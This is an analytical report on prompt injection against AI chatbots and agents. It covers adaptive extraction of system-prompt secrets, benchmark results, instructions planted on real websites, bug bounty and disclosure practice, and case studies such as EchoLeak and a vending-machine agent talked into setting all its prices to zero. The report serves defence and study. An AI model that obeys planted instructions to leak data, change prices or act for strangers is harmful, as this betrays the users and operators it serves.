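An attacker that learns from refusals can eventually break defences that hold at first. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, making ten attempts per round and adapting to each refusal. For a long time it got nothing, or only scraps of the instructions, and then it suddenly obtained the secrets. Among the defences that relied on a model, the weakest failed in round 39 and the strongest in round 277, after nearly 2,800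 attempts. All of them had survived the first 25 rounds without a major leak, so a test that stopped there would have made them look safe.

An output filter written in ordinary code had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the scoring could have missed some. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring looked for exact matches with much the same text, so a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Radware had got data out of ChatGPT in roughly that way. The study also comes partly from Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. Still, persuasion doesn't work on a text comparison, however many rounds the test lasts.

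For an attacker with many targets, the success rate of a finished attack matters more than the success rate during the search for one. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks to the same Claude and GPT models again, at least half worked again. A rate of 0.5% therefore measures how hard it is to find a text that works. If an attacker then sends that text to a thousand inboxes, the attempts are not independent tries at 0.5%, because every copy shares whatever made the original work.

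### Better scores on newer models

The models in both contests are now old. Gray Swan has since held more rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for indirect injection against agents in the form that companies release. Developers now quote Gray Swan's test results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

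| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent writing software | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

The clearest sign of progress is the drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which The Decoder reports from Anthropic's own system card. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same benchmark with the same number of tries. The 27.1% for indirect injection in 2025 comes from different attacks, tasks and counting methods, so it can't fairly be compared with the 2.0%.

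Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) calls the model the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. The tests included a safeguard that customers also get, a classifier that can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The result therefore partly reflects the safeguard as well as the model itself.

Google's models started out weaker but have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reused 2,679 attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, attacks reused from Gray Swan's contests worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The two measurements may have used different sets of attacks.

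OpenAI's results still show a gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks arrived directly in the chat and higher ones when they arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than a GPT-5.6 model. That suggests the newer model is less likely to produce forbidden text, but it doesn't show how often the model obeys a planted instruction.

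Customers can already use newer models than these. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The newer models may be more resistant than their predecessors, but they are not necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. That weakness would matter to a shop whose customers lie about what a manager has promised, and a benchmark of planted instructions might not reveal it.

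### How much the better scores prove

Scores on reused attacks can improve faster than security does. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the data on attacks against its own models to help make them more robust. A later model from that developer may therefore score well partly because it was trained on those attacks or similar ones. That training protects customers against known attacks, but the score doesn't show how the model will handle new ones.

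The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is a very good result and fits a true rate of zero, but it can't rule out a rate of one or two in a hundred. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about one time in 20. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts while writing software but often failed when it used a screen.

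Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. They tested four versions of Gemini and several models that anyone can download and run, among them Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The downloadable models resisted the attacks poorly despite their high scores on tests of ability, which is a concern for operators who choose them to save money.

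That test was harsher than a normal deployment in two ways. Google switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. A model might do that and still refuse to send someone's bank details. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, and every model became less resistant when the attacker became more capable. The advances that improve agents also improve automated attackers, so a low rate from last year's contest may not last.

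Fixed tests have made defences look stronger than they were. Kurakin and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who adapted to each of twelve popular defences raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-Mini showed the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator comparing two products should therefore check whether the attackers in each test could adapt, how many tries they had and which safeguards were running.

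### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers also use successful attacks to train models to resist them. A large collection of attacks may be less useful than its size suggests, because it may contain the same attack many times over. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a direct test of this by researchers from KTH in Sweden, the University of Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang University in China.

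The researchers ran two published attack programs against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods that appeared in neither training set.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest failure rate against any of the three methods was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller collection. The researchers ran four such comparisons in different set-ups, and the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three.

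They attribute the result at least partly to repetition. An attack program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on task after task. Both programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared only wording, so a reworded version of the same trick could pass. A model trained on thousands of these rewordings learns to resist a few tricks but may remain vulnerable to the rest.

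The evidence is suggestive but limited. The two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, so chance could explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them, which makes the rates much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. They tested small models, which may learn from repetition differently from the large ones that companies sell.

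Human contests also produce repeated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data but kept attacks that differed by a few words. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The thousands of successes in such a contest therefore include repeats of the same discovery. A company that advertises testing against thousands of successful attacks should also be able to say how many different techniques they represent.

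As a remedy, the researchers sort attacks by technique, reward the attack program for finding new techniques, and train the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers who kept adapting for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

The trained agent also completed 64.95% of normal tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before training. Measuring this matters because an agent that stopped working whenever a document looked suspicious would have a low attack success rate but be useless.

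### Instructions planted on real websites

Competitions measure how often attacks work when people are trying hard, not how often an agent will meet an attack in normal use. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for planted instructions on live websites. Most of their data came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

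The team searched these pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, since many pages only discuss the subject. It confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. Targeted searches of two other services, which catalogue computers connected to the internet, brought the total to about 15,300. The extra finds can't help estimate how common the practice is, because the team searched specifically for suspicious text.

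In the archive, about eight pages in every million contained a planted instruction. These pages were concentrated on 285 hosts, because one site can repeat the same text on thousands of pages. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, so the total is again far larger than the number of different ideas.

Most of the instructions do not look like attempts at theft. In the archive, about 81% came from the website's own operator and only 1.8% from users' comments and similar contributions. Across the whole collection, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to expose visiting bots. The most common template told a model to return random numbers, which would spoil the output of a program copying the site. These operators are trying to keep bots away, as others do with a notice asking them not to enter.

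About 1,500 instructions were written to manipulate reputations, for example by making a model treat one page as the authority on a subject. Another template, on 359 pages of a single host, instructed models to send their users to a different website. These are closer to the attacks operators fear, since they could mislead the person who asked the question.

The count probably misses the best-disguised instructions. The search relied on known phrases, so a planted request written as ordinary business text, like the email in EchoLeak, might not match any of them. The archive also contains only public pages, so the survey would not find attacks sent by email, web form or personal link, like those on Copilot and Salesforce's agents.

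Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages containing them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest compliance rate, at 8%. When the input kept the page's structure, such as headings and hidden sections, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An operator can therefore reduce this risk somewhat by changing how its software prepares pages, without changing the model.

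An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet a planted instruction roughly once every four months. If it obeyed 8% of them, it would obey one about every four years, and the result would often be a spoiled summary. But agents don't choose pages at random, and a thief would plant instructions where valuable agents, such as those that can make payments, are likely to look. The average is therefore of little use for estimating the risk to an operator whose agent someone has deliberately targeted.

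The study is good evidence that people are planting instructions in web pages and that some models occasionally obey them under controlled conditions. It does not identify anyone who lost money or data as a result. To prove such a loss, investigators would need the records of an agent that visited one of these pages and acted on what it read, and those records belong to the agent's operator.

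## How flaws are reported, judged and published

Operators seldom publish the records that would show how often their chatbots or agents broke the rules. The public usually learns about a flaw because a customer, researcher, journalist or thief found it, or because the law required the company to report it. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as a flaw, so one may pay a researcher for a finding while another calls a similar one expected behaviour.

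### Five ways a flaw becomes known

The quickest way to publicise a flaw is for a customer to post about it. Ashley Beauchamp publicised DPD's swearing chatbot with just a post on X, but the post showed what the bot wrote without explaining why. Funny failures also spread more easily this way. Fewer people would share a screenshot of a bot revealing a stranger's address than one of a bot writing a rude poem, even though revealing the address is more harmful.

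Bounty reports can reveal more serious flaws, though the public may learn little about them. Synack, a security company, pays outside testers to examine its clients' systems. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes a client's login page that accepted any name. The page led to a chatbot that offered to look up employee data and ran whatever database commands Pandya typed. He copied ten rows from a table of people as proof and reported the flaw, and Synack paid him. He later found that the bot could also read files on the server.

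Pandya called this his first vulnerability involving a language model, but he hardly had to trick the model, because the login check had failed and the chatbot's database account could read far more than it should have. He doesn't name the company, so an employee whose details were in that table could not learn from his article that they had been exposed. He also doesn't say how much he received or mention a fix.

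Security firms usually explain a flaw in more detail when they publish after a coordinated disclosure. Varonis published its SearchLeak report after Microsoft had repaired the leak, and it described each of the three weaknesses in Microsoft's search page. Such reports rarely include the number of failed attempts. Security firms also can't see the vendor's records, so they depend on the vendor to learn whether anyone else used the flaw.

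A journalist can question both sides and sometimes change the outcome. After CBC contacted BMW Toronto, the dealership reinstated its chatbot's offer for Zack Giacomelli's car. But a story about one customer can't show how many others received a wrong figure.

Breach notices contain facts that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, such as when the Instagram takeovers began and how many people they may have affected. But Meta could file its notice without explaining what the language model had done. Breach notification laws also cover only personal data, so a company would not normally have to file a notice if its chatbot gave away money or goods.

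### When a tricked model counts as a security flaw

Most companies judge a report by what the attacker gained. Microsoft calls attacks that change a model's response without altering the model "inference manipulation". It bases their severity on security impact and assesses offensive or false content separately. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing service, pays nothing for showing that planted text can influence its Copilot's output, but it may pay if the text exposes another customer's data or causes an unauthorised action. The software company Red Hat classes harmful content as "AI safety" and does not treat it as a security vulnerability.

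Under this test, EchoLeak is a vulnerability and DPD's poem is not, which seems right. The test works less well for an agent that misuses a power it was given. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine was allowed to change prices, and a journalist persuaded it to set them all to zero. The manipulation exposed no data and bypassed no technical permission, but the owner still lost money.

Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text usually don't qualify for a bounty. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. This difficulty is a good reason not to offer a bounty, but it doesn't affect how dangerous a jailbreak is.

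Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared 264 AI companies' rules for reporting flaws in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
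| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The most common reasons for excluding flaws were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight policies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five policies excluded results that could not be reproduced consistently. Two excluded flaws because the company could not patch them. This is the least convincing reason, because operators particularly need to know about a weakness that will remain. The study ended in August 2025, and several large companies have changed their rules since.

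### What four large companies pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic each run one bounty programme for ordinary security flaws and another for problems specific to AI. Google has a dedicated AI bounty programme, and Microsoft has one for its consumer Copilot.

| Programme | Date of rules | Prompt injection and agent misuse | Jailbreaks | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | March 25, 2026 | Pays for planted text that makes a victim's agent cause harm or leak data | No, except in private campaigns | $7,500 |
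| OpenAI, security | Payments raised by November 3, 2026 | Pays for access beyond a user's permissions | No | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic, security | May 7, 2026 | Does not name prompt injection | No | No maximum in the policy |
| Anthropic, model safety | Undated | Does not cover it | Pays for universal jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | October 6, 2025 | Pays for harmful actions and leaks of a victim's data | No | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
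| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Last revised April 7, 2026 | Pays if someone other than the attacker is affected | No, if only the content is at issue | $30,000; $8,000 for inference manipulation |

OpenAI (2026) created its safety bounty for risks that don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. A planted instruction qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that such thresholds exclude most real findings when a system behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

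The objection is partly right. An attack that works 8% of the time would miss OpenAI's 50% threshold and earn nothing, yet someone who emailed it to 1,000 people could expect about 80 successes. But the threshold applies only to the finished attack, so failures while developing it don't count. Many successful attacks in Gray Swan's second contest worked again when repeated, so a researcher who keeps refining an attack could often reach 50%. OpenAI might still never hear about the less reliable ones.

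The top payment for planted instructions is also low. Quinn reports a maximum of $7,500 for the safety bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security bounty now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in core products, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other, so a researcher's payment could depend more on how the flaw is classified than on the damage an attacker could do.

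Microsoft's rules have a similar effect. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $30,000 for a report of critical code injection, but only up to $8,000 for critical inference manipulation, or $12,000 if the report also qualifies as information disclosure. Microsoft normally pays nothing for leaked system prompts or for types of flaw it is already working to fix broadly. The second exclusion saves it from paying repeatedly for one problem, but also gives researchers less reason to check whether an old weakness has survived in another product, as happened in SearchLeak.

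The enterprise assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had its own bounty only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only for participants in a hacking event. Microsoft reviews other reports and may pay for them under different programmes. The event's rules excluded insecurely designed agents that customers had built. Someone who finds a flaw in such an agent has to report it to the customer, which may have nobody to receive it.

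Anthropic limits its security bounty to its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. It welcomes reports of ways around the confirmation step in Claude Code, its programming agent, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, if they extract detailed information about biological threats, so tricking a shop's agent into a refund would not qualify.

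Google's AI bug bounty rules distinguish between forbidden text and harmful actions. The programme excludes jailbreaks, as well as prompt injections that affect only content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists attacks that qualify, such as planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door. The $30,000 top reward includes a multiplier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google says in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports before the programme started.

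Higher payments also attract bad reports. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about its products through a separate bounty for open-source software because automated submissions had risen sharply. Many of them were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified reports written by AI. Genuine reports now face more competition for reviewers' attention.

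### Two reports that companies turned down

In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, showed that Google's Gemini assistant would read instructions written in invisible characters. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) explains that an attacker could hide such text in an email or calendar invitation and wait for the user to ask for a summary. Google declined to fix the flaw. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google called the attack social engineering and said the responsibility lay with the user.

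Markopoulos responded by publicising the risk. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* argues that the risk is serious because Gemini is closely integrated with Google's email and calendar, so hidden text could change a meeting's apparent organiser or lead users to malicious websites. Google's reason for refusing is weak, because users can hardly guard against text they can't see. The refusal may still have been consistent with Google's bounty rules, which it published the same week. A summary that sends someone's email to a thief would qualify for payment, but a misleading summary is a content problem.

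The security company Tenable had trouble even submitting its report that a file's name could carry instructions to GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. According to the timeline in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable first asked GitHub for a contact on July 9, 2025. GitHub would accept reports only through the bounty platform HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6, Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, and Microsoft opened a case that day.

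Microsoft decided this was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should prevent the attack. The feature asks programmers whether they trust a project's files before allowing some functions to run. Tenable published its finding anyway, along with Microsoft's reason. Microsoft has a point, since a user who declines to trust the files should be safe. But programmers often have to work on strangers' code, and a person who trusts a project enough to open it may not expect a filename to contain instructions for the assistant.

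Other refusals followed from published rules. The security company TecnetOne says Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot by the engineer John Russell because they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. One was about exposing the system prompt, which Microsoft's bounty program explicitly excludes.

A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw isn't always final. The security company Zenity told SecurityWeek that several vendors had marked its findings "won't fix". Google and Salesforce then told the same publication that they had fixed the flaws in their products. Either the companies changed their minds or Zenity's information was out of date. Either way, someone who read only the first version of the story would have thought the flaws were still open.

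### Why CVE numbers fit hosted assistants poorly

The CVE catalogue works best for software that people install. Each entry identifies a product and its affected versions, so users can check their version and install an update. Users of a hosted assistant can do neither, because the vendor makes changes on its own servers. Zafran, a security company, adds that the fault may lie in the model, the document search, the code that calls tools or the hosting settings, and that a single identifier is a poor fit for such a mixture.

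Fixes are also hard to check because a model can respond differently to the same attack. Suppose an attack worked 50% of the time, and a customer tries it five times after the vendor announces a fix. If nothing had changed, all five tries would fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures are good evidence of a fix. But if the attack originally worked 8% of the time, all five tries would fail about 66% of the time without any fix. The customer would need about 42 failures in a row for similar confidence, assuming the tries are independent. Even then, an unrelated update to the model might have stopped the attack.

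Minutes from a CVE Board meeting describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should receive CVE numbers. The working group drafting it thinks most of these flaws arise in the applications built around models. The Copilot and Instagram cases fit this view, and it means many AI flaws could have ordinary entries in the catalogue.

AI flaws already in the catalogue can also be hard to find. ShareLeak's summary, for example, did not mention planted instructions. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, designed a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI models, flaws in the software used to build AI, and flaws unrelated to AI. Any count of prompt injections in the catalogue depends on such sorting.

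Sometimes a company has no good excuse for not publishing a flaw. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that planted instructions could make programming agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount, but that none of them issued a CVE or a public advisory. These tools did have versions, and people still using an old one didn't get the warning that CVEs were originally meant to provide.

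### What a CVSS score leaves out

CVSS uses a fixed formula to score a flaw from its features. For a flaw that affects only one component, version 3.1 adds a value for impact to a value for ease of attack, then rounds the total up to one decimal place. A complete loss of confidentiality, with no damage to data or service, contributes about 3.6. An easy attack over a network that requires no login contributes about 3.9 if the victim doesn't have to do anything, or 2.8 if the victim has to act. The rounded totals are 7.5 for ShareLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak.

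The formula therefore takes a full point off when an attack needs one click, but it doesn't account for how often the attack works. An assessor can rate an attack's complexity as low or high, which is a crude way to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 95% one. The formula also doesn't account for how much the assistant can read, so a leak from an intern's mailbox and one from the finance director's can have the same base score.

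A single score also has to cover every weakness in a chained attack. SearchLeak's 6.5 covers three, each of which might have looked minor on its own. Customers can't tell from the score whether any weakness left in place could become part of another attack.

Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, still considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings and thinks it falls short mainly on AI safety, where the harm depends on the customer. That view is reasonable for a leak of company records, but for an agent that makes purchases, a short description of what an attacker could make it do would probably be more useful than any score. According to tianpan.co, OWASP has proposed a separate score for AI systems, AIVSS, because CVSS was designed for code rather than agent behaviour.

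### From report to publication

The dates below cover three leaks of business data, a chat filter that visitors could bypass, and the takeover of Instagram accounts.

| Flaw | First report to the company | Repair | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Finished in May 2025 | June 11, 2025 |
| ShareLeak | November 24, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | CVE on January 22, 2026; details in April |
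| SearchLeak | Date not given | By June 15, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| Eurostar | June 11, 2025 | Date not given; at least partly before publication | December 22, 2025 |
| Instagram | None known; abuse began April 17, 2026 | Tool switched off May 31, 2026 | Press on June 1; breach notice on June 5 |

The researchers who found the first four flaws waited for the company to repair at least part of the problem before publishing. In Eurostar's case the wait was 194 days, partly because the company had lost the report. The full explanation of ShareLeak came about three months after the patch, which gave Microsoft time to check its repair but kept customers waiting for details.

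Meta switched off the support tool used in the Instagram attacks on the day it discovered them, while Microsoft took about four months to finish repairing EchoLeak. The difference makes Meta's response look better than it was, because switching off a tool is much quicker than repairing one that has to stay in service. Criminals had also been using the Instagram flaw for weeks before Meta acted, and a private report in April might have prevented most of the damage.

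### Legal protection for people who test in good faith

Testing someone else's chatbot can break its terms of use and possibly the law. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Without one, a researcher who finds a flaw by accident may decide that reporting it is too risky, especially after hearing that a Eurostar executive brought up blackmail with testers.

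*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a wider system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It recommended standard report forms with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and a way to pass each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports matters because many operators build on the same few models. A trick that works on one shop's agent may work on hundreds of others, and a researcher can't be expected to contact every operator.

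Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that did not. Many operators that buy a chatbot from a supplier probably have policies that don't mention AI, since they don't think of themselves as AI companies.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy includes a safe harbour in the company's own wording. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research it considers to be in good faith, provided that the tester avoids other people's data, does no damage and makes no threats. HackerOne's record of the policy has separate fields for a general safe harbour and an AI one, but both are empty. Anthropic's promise still applies, but the empty fields are no evidence that the company has adopted a shared standard.

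Anthropic alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith, and its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose data the tester happened to see. The promise covers research into "vulnerabilities", but the same policy puts jailbreaks outside the programme. Someone who emails a jailbreak to the address Anthropic provides would probably be safe, but the policy could make that clearer.

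Researchers who are protected from lawsuits may still not be free to publish. Anthropic's security policy supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Its jailbreak bounty is much stricter. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal even a repaired jailbreak without permission. There is a good case for secrecy about biological threats, but that secrecy prevents the public from judging how often the safeguards fail.

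### Who does the reporting

Many of the best-documented leaks come from firms that sell security products or services, including Varonis, Radware and Tenable. These firms have the skills to find complicated flaws, and a dramatic discovery is good advertising. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but still calls Zenity's demonstration of a data leak "sobering reading".

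Vendors repaired most of the leaks that security firms described, so the flaws were generally real. Their bias is more likely to affect which flaws become known and how alarming they sound. A leak in Microsoft's assistant makes headlines, while one in a local shop's chatbot probably isn't worth looking for. Security firms also have little reason to publish tests that found no flaws.

Incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news and decide whether each event caused harm. Its *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* classifies SearchLeak as an incident with real harm on the grounds that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited", but the only known successful attack was the researchers' own test. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) similarly treats flaws that Johann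 Rehberger and others had found as a "realized" attack.

The monitor doesn't always make this mistake. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* covers a study by Immersive Labs, which sells security training. The entry classifies the study as a hazard and notes that it reports no actual harm. In the study, 88% of participants got a chatbot to reveal sensitive information. That figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the rates per attempt in Gray Swan's contests. Anyone counting entries in the monitor would have to read each one to separate thefts from demonstrations and surveys.

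The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues examined its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and found that most of those they linked to AI vendors involved unsafe content, while the vendors' policies focused on technical flaws. Unsafe content may be more common, but it is also easier to notice because the user sees it, whereas the victim of a well-executed data leak sees an ordinary-looking answer.

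Neither database includes unreported failures, and some are likely to stay hidden. A shop that discovers its agent has been giving away stock usually has no legal duty to announce it, because no personal data has leaked. The customers who received the stock have even less reason to report the failure.

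## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine cases where the published record shows fairly clearly what went wrong. It leaves out Air Canada's chatbot because it gave its wrong answer to an honest question, and the Binance theft because nobody has explained what the attackers did to the company's AI tool.

| Case | Who did it | Where the text came in | What the system could do | What failed | What the company changed |
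|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet of Watsonville | Website visitors | Chat | Reply | Instructions and training | Supplier shut the bot down on that site and updated its software |
| DPD | A customer | Chat | Reply | Instructions or training; no filter stopped the reply | Disabled the AI element |
| Wall Street Journal vending machine | Invited journalists | Chat and forged documents | Set prices, order stock | The model's judgement | Newer model and a supervising agent, which also gave way |
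| Instagram resets | Criminals | Support request | Reset passwords | An address check in code | Switched the tool off |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Email | Search company files, show images | A classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted sites | Repairs on Microsoft's servers |
| SearchLeak | Researchers | A link the victim clicked | Search the victim's mail and files | Link text treated as instructions; late output conversion; a permitted site that forwarded data | A repair, details unpublished |
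| ShareLeak | Researchers | SharePoint form | Read business records, send email | The model's judgement; nothing held the email back | Patch |
| PipeLeak | Researchers | Sales enquiry form | Read customer records, send email | The model's judgement; nothing held the email back | Human confirmation by default |
| Eurostar | A security tester | Altered chat history | Reply | A signature check in code, then the model's judgement | Fixed at least some of the flaws |

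Similar failures caused very different losses. DPD's customer and the Journal's reporters both got a model to break its rules, but DPD's chatbot could only produce text, such as a poem, while the system the reporters used could set prices.

People who dealt with a system directly mostly harmed its operator. The Instagram thieves were the exception, because Meta's system could act on accounts that didn't belong to the person asking.

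Few of the changes made the model itself harder to fool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists leaks from more than a dozen AI products and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data got out. This is a sensible first repair because a company can test whether it works without having to anticipate every possible wording of an attack. But it leaves the model as easy to fool as before, which helps explain why researchers kept finding new leaks in the same products.

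### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, text that an attacker can influence and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't steal the data this way, even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-sharing service. It could open a user's private projects, read public problem reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them. An email account is nearly as risky, since strangers can write to it and it holds private messages.

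Users can also assemble the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets them mix tools from different suppliers. Each supplier may have built a reasonable product, but none sees the whole set of tools, so Willison thinks vendors can't protect users who mix them.

The trifecta fits the Copilot leaks and the web forms well, since each needed a stranger's text, private data and an exit.

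It doesn't fit the Journal's vending machine. The reporters wanted free goods, and the agent's authority over prices was enough to get them without any private data leaving the system. It doesn't fit the email that made OpenAI's test agent resign on its user's behalf either.

In the Instagram case, the danger came from the power to reset a password. This is less obvious because someone could also describe the reset link as private data sent to an outsider. But a tool that let the thief choose a new password without sending anything would have been just as harmful.

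Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, called the trifecta a helpful rule of thumb but not a complete defence. According to Poireault, Fogel said the same of Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three properties unless a person approves what it does. Fogel added that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. An operator can therefore use the trifecta to look for leaks, but an agent that spends money or changes records needs a separate check of what it may do and for whom.

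### Judgement, code and chains

The model's judgement failed in the Chevrolet, DPD and vending machine cases, but if Meta's account is right, the Instagram resets were a failure of ordinary code.

The other five cases each chained a model failure with a software failure. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, the model followed text it should have ignored, and the surrounding software let the result out. In Eurostar's case the software failed first, when faulty code let altered messages past the filter, and the model then obeyed them.

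When an attack relies on a chain of steps, the company can choose where to intervene. Fixing the code is usually better than fixing the model, because a programmer can test the fix and it still works when the model is fooled.

### Two flaws that needed no persuasion

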